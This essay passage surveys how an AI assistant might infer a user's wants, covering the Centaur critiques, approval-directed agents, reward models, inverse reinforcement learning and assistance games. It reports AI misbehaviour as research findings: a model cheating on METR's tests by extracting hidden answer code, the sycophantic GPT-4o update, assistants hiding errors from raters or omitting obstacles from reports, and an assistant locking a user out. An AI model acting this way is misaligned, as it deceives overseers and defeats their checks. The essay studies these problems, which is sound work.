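Several critics suspected that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attributed much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

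In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, changing the text in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. With only the choices left, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With the instructions removed or replaced, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice. They also reported that it did significantly better with the complete text in every case, and said that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

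The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the transcripts showed participants pressing other keys despite the instruction to press J. Anyone reading such a transcript would expect them to keep ignoring the instruction. The results from the condition that left only the participants' choices in the transcript are harder to explain away, because the model had no information about the task there.

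Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on many more experiments. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing parts of the text in stages. They measured the share of each model's advantage over chance that remained, so 1 means no loss and 0 means the model performs at chance.

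| What the model could read | Share retained |
| --- | --- |
| Complete text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Generic phrases in place of what participants saw and the results | −0.12 |
| Little more than the past choices | −0.26 |

On average, past choices alone are not enough to predict the next one, although Oh and Gobet confirm that they were enough on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined. The models depend mainly on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This answers the broadest form of the criticism fairly well for models trained the way Centaur was.

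The figure of 0.84 matters more for the file assistant. In many of these experiments, the instructions give participants their aim, such as learning which trees grow best. Without that text, the models kept most of their predictive advantage. They may have inferred the aim from the points or predicted the key presses without representing any aim, and the loss would be the same either way. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity, in which someone may repeat a choice because it was well rewarded, because they tend to repeat choices regardless of reward, or for both reasons. The researchers built artificial choosers with known amounts of each influence to check a model's response against the truth, but they do not claim that removing inputs can uniquely identify the algorithm inside a model.

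Other critics examined how Centaur behaves when it generates choices itself and continues from its own earlier answers. Binz and colleagues had reported encouraging results. In a gambling task that tests how people explore, Centaur scored 54.12 on average and people scored 52.78. But Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that in some runs of another task Centaur failed to adapt at all after the rewards had switched. On a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. A designer who wants to ask what the woman would type several steps into an imagined situation has reason to worry about these results.

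Researchers also disagree about what can be inferred about a model's internal workings from its accurate predictions. Binz and colleagues found that after training on Psych-101, Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that many different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour. They report that models without this training could match people's choices about as well as Centaur on one of the central tasks, given some information about the task's structure, and could also reach high similarity to brain activity.

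Centaur's developers have said little in public about the tests with altered instructions, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not respond to its questions about Liu and Ding's findings. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study. He thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks. The original paper's results on unfamiliar experiments partly answer the critics, because past choices alone would not obviously explain them. The paper also describes turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as future work.

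### One person's choices

Even if no one had challenged Centaur, it would not be a model of the particular woman at the keyboard. Psych-101 does not link a participant's data across experiments, so Centaur mostly learned how people in general behave. Asano and colleagues collected 261,551 choices from 591 people who each completed several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. On tasks involving risk or delay, when the earlier choices came from a different category of task, its loss was 0.720, compared with 0.802 for Centaur. The gains depended on using that person's own earlier choices.

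They also found signs of individual tendencies in the model's internal activity, and these tendencies carried over between tasks. This counts against the idea that a model trained for prediction has nothing recognisably human inside it. But the researchers had to decide which tendencies to look for, and had known measures of behaviour to compare them with. A general willingness to take risks is also much less specific than wanting to keep the March draft.

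Better prediction doesn't necessarily make a better assistant, either. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested many language models on a dataset 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant consistently made it worse at predicting what people do. This is not very surprising, because people make mistakes. A good model of the woman's typing would give some probability to her accidentally deleting the March draft, but she would want her assistant to stop her.

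## Acting on the predictions directly: imitation and approval

A designer who has a good model of the human policy could use its predictions directly, without representing what the human wants. The file assistant could imitate its user by doing whatever it predicts she would do in its place, or it could do whatever it predicts she would approve of. Developers already train chat assistants in roughly these two ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model first learns to copy ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and how reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to produce responses that score well on a set of reward signals.

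### Doing what she would do

Suppose the woman has often tidied folders herself by typing commands. When she asks the assistant to get rid of the old drafts, it predicts the command she would type next, runs it, and predicts again. If she usually opens a file before deleting it, the assistant will open the March draft, find it full of comments, and predict that she would leave it alone. It can get this right without any entry for "wants to keep this file".

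An AI that imitates the woman also has no incentive to seize the keyboard, because she has never tidied a folder by writing "thanks" into the AI's input. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that prediction is a simple objective, so they are more hopeful about training a model to really pursue it than to pursue other objectives. They assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can and doesn't steer events to make its later predictions easier.

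But the assistant would copy her mistakes too. If she deletes a file she wanted once in every 200 decisions, an assistant that samples from its predictions will delete about 50 wanted files over 10,000 decisions. If the designer instead had it always take the most probable action, it would avoid her rare mistakes but still repeat her habitual ones. A user who answers "y" to "Delete old files?" 95% of the time, just to dismiss the prompt, would get an assistant that answers "y" every time.

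The designer might ask the model to predict a session that ends with her typing "thanks, that's perfect", to get her best work instead of her typical work. But in some sessions that end this way, she hasn't noticed that the March draft is gone. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is hard to avoid because a designer can ask for predictions given what the model's "camera" records, but not given a fact about the world. The camera is their term for whatever turns the world into training data. In an example they take from earlier work, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts only the picture can't distinguish a safe diamond from one stolen by a thief who put a screen in front of the lens.

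### Doing what she would approve of

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the other option in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates the rating that a human named Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real one could, with computers and assistants to help him.

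Arthur considers what Hugh would think of the action itself, which is different from having the goal of making Hugh pleased. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if there are better ones that Hugh wouldn't understand. Christiano accepts this limitation because he expects the approach to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does sloppy work and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* makes a similar point about misreading people's preferences. An agent acting on an interpretation that is only roughly right would still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, so people could correct the rest later.

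How cautious Arthur is depends on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests rating a wrong decision to drive very badly and penalising excess caution only slightly. If Hugh gave needless caution 0.995, for instance, Arthur would stay off the bridge. On the same scale, the file assistant would ask about the March draft unless it was more than about 99.5% sure that she didn't want it.

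Someone still has to tell Arthur what "approval" means. If Arthur already understands English, Christiano would ask it in English how Hugh would rate the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. This relies on Arthur connecting "Hugh" and "understood" to the right things. If Arthur can learn only from examples, Hugh enters some ratings and Arthur extrapolates. Christiano notes that a clever enough Arthur will then learn that approval refers to whatever Hugh later enters. He still considers this much better than an agent that plans to maximise its reward, because Arthur would not try to manipulate the entries, but he wouldn't use it where the stakes are high. He also notes that someone other than Hugh might enter the ratings, so the cat on the keyboard is a problem here too.

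In current training, a reward model takes the place of the imagined Hugh. People compare pairs of responses, and the model learns a score r that predicts their choices. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher is preferred about 88% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The people comparing the responses may have had only a minute or two, whereas Christiano's Hugh considers each action at length.

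### The simulated human at a keyboard

Shah's reply to Wentworth about common sense was a version of the approval proposal. He described training as a set of constraints requiring the policy to choose, for each instruction in the training data, the action that people most approved of. Many policies satisfy those constraints, and Shah thought the most natural one was plausibly a policy that predicts people's opinions of its actions.

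Wentworth answered that it depends on what "natural" means. If it means predictive accuracy, the most natural option is his simulated human at a keyboard, which predicts what she would type even where that differs from what she wants. He added that if a human can't solve a problem by typing something into a keyboard, a simulation of her typing won't solve it either. Shah expected training to find something simpler because predicting what a person wants takes much less computation than simulating the room she is sitting in.

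Suppose the woman reviews 1,000 pieces of the file assistant's work and presses a key to approve or reject each one. The designers train a model on the results. They hope it will learn the concept "the work is right", but it could also learn "the user will press approve". The two concepts agree in 980 cases. In the other 20, she approves bad work or rejects good work. Because each label is the key she pressed, the first concept matches 980 labels and the second matches all 1,000, so training the model to fit the labels favors the second.

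A model that predicts key presses from whether the work is right should give the matching key a probability of 98%. Its average cross-entropy loss is then 0.098 nats, or 98 nats over the whole set. A model that could predict every key press would have a loss of almost zero. Ten times as much data would make the total gap ten times as large. The record does not mark the 20 cases as mistakes, and if the designers then train the assistant to maximise predicted approval, it will learn to produce more of the bad work that she approves.

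### Slips, short rules and prior knowledge

The size of the gap depends on what went wrong in those 20 cases. If her finger slipped at random, no model can predict when it will slip. The best prediction still gives a 98% probability to the key that matches the quality of the work, so the second concept has no advantage. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove a related result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). If a rater's view of events is merely noisy and she reasons correctly about what she sees, her choices still reveal how she values each outcome, up to a constant.

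Suppose, though, that only 8 of the 20 were slips. In the other 12, the assistant had deleted a file she wanted, the summary on her screen didn't mention it, and she pressed approve. A model can learn to predict those 12 approvals, which would bring its average loss to about 0.047 nats per case. Over the 1,000 cases, its total loss would be 51 nats lower than that of a model that relies on whether the work is right.

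Simplicity might still favour the right concept. A learner could trade off how well a concept fits against how many bits it takes to specify. An advantage of 51 nats is worth about 74 bits, so this learner would choose the second concept only if specifying it took fewer than 74 extra bits. A simulation of a woman, a keyboard and a room would take vastly more, which supports Shah. But a much shorter rule covers the 12 cases: she approves if the work is right or if the summary leaves out the mistake. Picking one pattern out of a store of a million takes about 20 bits, so the learner could add two or three patterns and stay under the limit, which would rise to about 740 bits with 10,000 cases. Real neural networks don't count bits this way, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that Wentworth's worry doesn't require anything as elaborate as his simulated human.

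A language model learns a great deal before anyone rates its work, and this prior knowledge can also help. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when she is wrong. In the idealised form of training they study, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how hard the developers push for high rewards. Suppose this multiplier is, on average, twice as large for responses that agree with a false belief as for responses that correct it. Agreement then rises from 50% to 67% if the model was undecided, but only from 1% to 2% if it already corrected the user 99% of the time.

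Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of the user's view. This depends on the pressure being moderate. A multiplier 100 times as large would raise agreement from 1% to about 50%. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible.

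Prior knowledge would help the file assistant avoid some mistakes more than others. A language model can learn from general text that people generally want to keep drafts with a colleague's comments in them, but not whether this woman has already copied the comments elsewhere. For questions like that, it depends on her feedback.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

The 12 predictable errors came from a summary that left something out. Lang and colleagues focused on this kind of gap in their 2024 analysis. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software by running commands, and the human rater sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

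Whether the assistant learns to hide errors depends on how suspicious she is. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to her if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and no attempt is worth 0. If she thinks a log with no error has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means no attempt, she values such a log at −0.6. Hiding the error then earns a better rating than showing it, although the result is worse for her. If she puts the chance at 90%, she values the log at −5.4, and hiding the error earns a worse rating than showing it.

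Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse result to stop her underestimating it. For instance, it might fill the log with details she would rather not read, because she would otherwise suspect it had done nothing. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that she rates highest but that isn't actually the best must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that she rates lower.

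They then tested a remedy in four small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three of the four, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining simulation, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had used the error-hiding instruction, so her ratings could reveal only an average value for the two, however many she gave.

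Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed the remedy further. They describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and approved. If the designers had known what the raters believed, they could have credited the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and it requires a model of the features a rater uses to think about what she sees. A designer who chose approval to avoid modelling the human's mind would still have to model her beliefs.

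Showing the raters more is simpler, and a dispute over a well-known experiment suggests how much this can matter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer. Training with a reward model based on general chat preferences increased raters' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

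Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories. The model in training was given versions so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They fully reran only one of the original setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their result is good evidence that a grader with enough information can make honest work the easiest way to score well.

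### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which they studied, and feedback that ordinary users give during normal use. OpenAI ran into trouble with user feedback in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

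Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the buttons, so we can't tell from this case how much of the change they caused.

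The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks that decided the release tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a message encouraging her to quit her job that afternoon, the button doesn't record what she thinks of the message a week later. Christiano's Hugh, who considers each action at length, would probably have sided with the testers.

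### A score that depends on how you count cheating

An automatic test can replace the human rater, and flattery doesn't affect its result. But the designers still have to assume that a system that passes the test has done the work properly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June that this assumption often failed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, and detected it more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same testing setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

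| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range where METR's tasks are reliable, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Based on other evidence, METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, but says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

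The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed the test without solving the task, and this happened on the tasks that mattered most for the measurement. This doesn't show that training on flawed tests taught the model to cheat. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But if developers had used the same tests as a reward and failed to detect the cheating, they would have reinforced it.

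Later models improved on at least one related measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and measures only one kind of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models that followed performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A user who reads only such a report would have no reason to withhold approval.

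## Inferring wants from the predicted actions

An assistant that copies its user's typing also copies her errors, and one that aims for her approval can get it by leaving a mistake out of its summary. If the assistant could infer what she is trying to achieve, it might avoid both problems. It could also act sensibly in situations where there is no record of what she does.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example of this last advantage. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate had varied so little that economists couldn't predict from past behaviour alone how people would respond to a lower one. They instead estimated what car owners prefer and calculated what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would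 leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice. It uses much the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning, which machine learning researchers developed independently.

### Running a model of choice backwards

Both fields start with a model of how wants lead to actions. The usual one is

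P(a | w) = exp(β·U_w(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·U_w(b)), or P(a | w) ∝ exp(β·U_w(a)) for short.

Here w is a hypothesis about what the person wants, a is an action, and U_w(a) is how good that action would be for someone who wanted w, including its expected later effects. The sum runs over every available action b. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. If she has two actions to choose from and one is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Researchers call someone who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

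Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(w | a) ∝ P(a | w) · P(w),

where P(w) is how plausible the hypothesis was before she acted. Suppose the file assistant considers two hypotheses equally likely: its user wants to keep drafts with comments in them, or she wants every old draft gone. It then sees her delete several old files by hand and skip one that has comments. Skipping it is better by 3 under the first hypothesis and worse by 3 under the second. With β = 1, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 95%. With β = 0.1 it rises only to 57%, because someone that careless could easily have skipped the file by accident.

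The randomness needn't mean she makes mistakes. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume that the chooser knows things the researcher can't see. Someone who nearly always orders coffee may have a good reason to order tea after sleeping badly.

### Aliens in a maze

People seem to infer each other's goals in roughly this way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants a dot moving through a small maze towards one of three labelled goals. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave the dot a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves fitted both. The model also gives A a higher probability, because a detour is unlikely for anyone who wants to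 reach B.

In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched up to four journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average judgements with three versions of the model and with a simple rule based only on the latest move.

| Correlation with people's judgements | Goal during the journey | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
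| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version matches people very closely in each experiment, but which version is best varies. In the first experiment, the version with one fixed goal did best at β = 0.5, because a fixed goal leaves carelessness as the only explanation for a detour. The version with changing goals did best at β = 2. The same paths can therefore be explained by a careless walker with a simple goal or a careful walker with a more complicated one.

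Baker and colleagues helped the participants by telling them that the dots were intelligent aliens and, in the first two experiments, by marking the possible goals on the screen. They built the same assumptions into the models, along with a penalty for each step. They also drew the paths themselves, so the aliens had no real goals to check the participants' answers against. The correlations are strong evidence about how people attribute goals, at least in simple mazes, but they don't measure how often such attributions are true.

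### Coffee, tea and the sign of β

A user orders drinks through her keyboard and types "coffee" 90% of the time and "tea" 10%. With two options, the model's probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value between them, and a product of about 2.2 gives 90% for coffee. The inferred difference in value therefore depends on the β assumed.

| Explanation | β | Value of coffee minus value of tea | Predicted share of "coffee" |
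| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She likes coffee much more and chooses somewhat carelessly | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| She likes coffee a little more and chooses carefully | 2 | 1.1 | 90% |
| She likes tea much more and tends to choose what she likes less | −1 | −2.2 | 90% |

All three explanations fit equally well, and more orders won't show which is right. The designers would know the product to within about 0.33 (one standard error) after 100 orders and about 0.01 after 100,000, but they still wouldn't know either of the two numbers multiplied to get it.

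The difference between the first two explanations is often harmless, since both favour coffee. It matters if the assistant has to weigh her drink against something whose value it learned in another way, such as a delay that it knows has a value of −1.5 to her on the same scale. Coffee is then worth the wait under the first explanation but not under the second. Under the third explanation, the assistant would bring her tea. That sounds absurd for most people but would be about right for someone who has spent a year trying to give up coffee and keeps ordering it.

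Even a designer who knew β exactly would face some ambiguity when actions have later consequences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that applies however rich the data are. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation s, and change the reward r to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The change gives her a bonus for being in a situation and takes it back, on average, when she moves on, so her behaviour stays the same. An assistant that sees her open the folder before deleting files can't tell whether she values having it open or only what she can do next. This makes no difference while actions keep the same effects. If the assistant can do things she couldn't, such as delete files without opening the folder, the two rewards may recommend different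 actions.

### Separating wants from the way a person pursues them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of the coffee problem. They replace β with a planner p, any rule that turns a reward function R into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and forgetfulness, and R contains what she wants. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

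If the AI already knows the human's policy π perfectly, for every situation she could be in, it can predict every keystroke, so watching her type more can't teach it anything. Every possible reward function R is still compatible with her behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. An AI that picks a compatible reward function and maximises it can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst it could do.

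The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find three very simple pairs that are no use to anyone:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the reward.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly good at getting it.
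- She wants, at each moment, to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she is perfectly bad at it.

Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so if the shortest program for her typing takes a million bits, no pair can take much less. Each of these three takes only slightly more. A sensible pair has to specify more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The shortest program for her typing may well work by representing what she wants, but in the first pair the whole program is part of the planner and none of it is labelled as a want.

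The designers also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. They can take any compatible (p, R), reverse the reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to write down, but an AI that maximised the reversed reward would work against everything she cares about.

Some people suggested limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the first useless pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners, so neither limit excludes all three. Counting the program's running time doesn't help much. The proofs depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that sensible pairs are more complex than the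 useless ones is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about human bias and disagreement. The argument about reversed rewards doesn't need that conjecture and seems to be enough for their main conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring wants is hopeless. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

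### Adding assumptions and evidence

The least demanding normative assumption is that β is positive, so that people tend to choose what they want. It rules out the tea-lover who orders coffee, and a designer who also sets β = 1 gets a single answer to the coffee problem. Much practical work relies on a similar assumption. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers are reasonably good at getting where they want to go, so assuming that they choose routes sensibly probably does little harm.

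A wrong model of behaviour can do a lot of harm when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A user who types "y" to "Delete old files?" 95% of the time, just to get rid of the prompt, is repeatedly risking her files. With β = 1, the model assigns deleting the files a value 2.9 higher for her than keeping them, and more data makes this estimate more certain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes this kind of inference as highly brittle when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

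The same work suggests also watching people do tasks whose rewards the designers already know. The designers might have the user sort 100 files according to written rules, then count her errors. They can estimate β from those errors and use it to infer her wants from how she sorts her own files. They have to assume that she was trying to follow the rules and that she is about equally careful with her own files, but both assumptions are easier to defend than a value of β picked for convenience. Her habits may also change. A new user who tries tea for a week may be finding out whether she likes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model uncertain or error-prone people assumed that their policy stayed fixed.

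The designers could also ask her which drink she prefers. Her answer would be useful, but it is one more piece of behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's π already covers her answer to any question. To infer her preference from the answer, the assistant needs to assume that people usually know what they want and usually try to tell the truth about it. These assumptions are reasonable, but they don't come from the keystrokes.

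Another kind of evidence is how she reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a strong hand, and matches his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew that the variable labelled "cards" stood for the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the symbol grounding problem, with the symbols now inside a human brain. So a designer who looks for the user's wants inside her brain has to work out what another set of unlabelled patterns stands for.

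### Inferring what she believes

Many apparent mistakes make sense once you know what the person believed. If the user deletes the March draft, she may not care about her colleague's comments, or she may think she has copied them elsewhere. An assistant that assumes she knows everything it knows will conclude that she doesn't care about the comments, while one that considers her beliefs might check whether the copy exists.

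*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for cases like this. The method assumes that a person tends to choose actions that would serve her goals if the world worked as she believes, though her beliefs may be wrong. The researchers first watch her do tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that best explain her actions. They then use those beliefs to infer what she is trying to do in new tasks.

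In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. For each key press, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

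This improves on treating every error as noise, but it relied heavily on knowing the rewards. With only one training task, anything a player did could be explained by a belief that every action led straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, such as nine landing sites in Lunar Lander. In a simulation, they also tried learning rewards and beliefs together. This beat random guessing but did much worse than their own method, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in support of that result. The beliefs they inferred were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks. Describing a user's beliefs about her files, her backups and her colleague's plans would take far more.

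*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related ambiguity, in which an agent's behaviour is consistent with several world models. The paper is about predicting how AI systems will act in new conditions, but the same difficulty applies to an AI trying to understand a person.

### Assistance games

So far the assistant has only watched. In an assistance game, it acts alongside the human while it is still unsure what she wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game as follows. At each step t, the situation is sₜ, the human takes action hₜ and the assistant takes action aₜ. Both try to maximise the same quantity,

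E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)],

where R is the reward they share and θ stands for whatever the human knows about the goal and the assistant doesn't. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it as she acts. Researchers also call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a name from 2016.

The uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is 80% sure that its user wants the March draft gone. It scores 1 for deleting a file she wants gone, −10 for deleting one she wants to keep, and −0.1 for asking her. Its expected score is −1.2 if it deletes the draft without asking, and 0.7 if it asks first and follows her answer. It should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. It also gains nothing by deceiving her about the result, because its score depends on θ and not on her rating.

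This works only if the assistant's ideas about θ and about her behaviour are roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a problem that could arise even if those ideas are right. A person who isn't fully rational gets less of what she wants than a perfect planner would get for her, so an AI that maximises her reward has a reason to take decisions away from her. If the user wrongly deletes one file in 200, the assistant could score better by locking her out of the folder. She might object to that more than to losing the file, but the assistant will take her objection into account only if the designers allowed θ to include a wish to make her own decisions.

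### What produces the input

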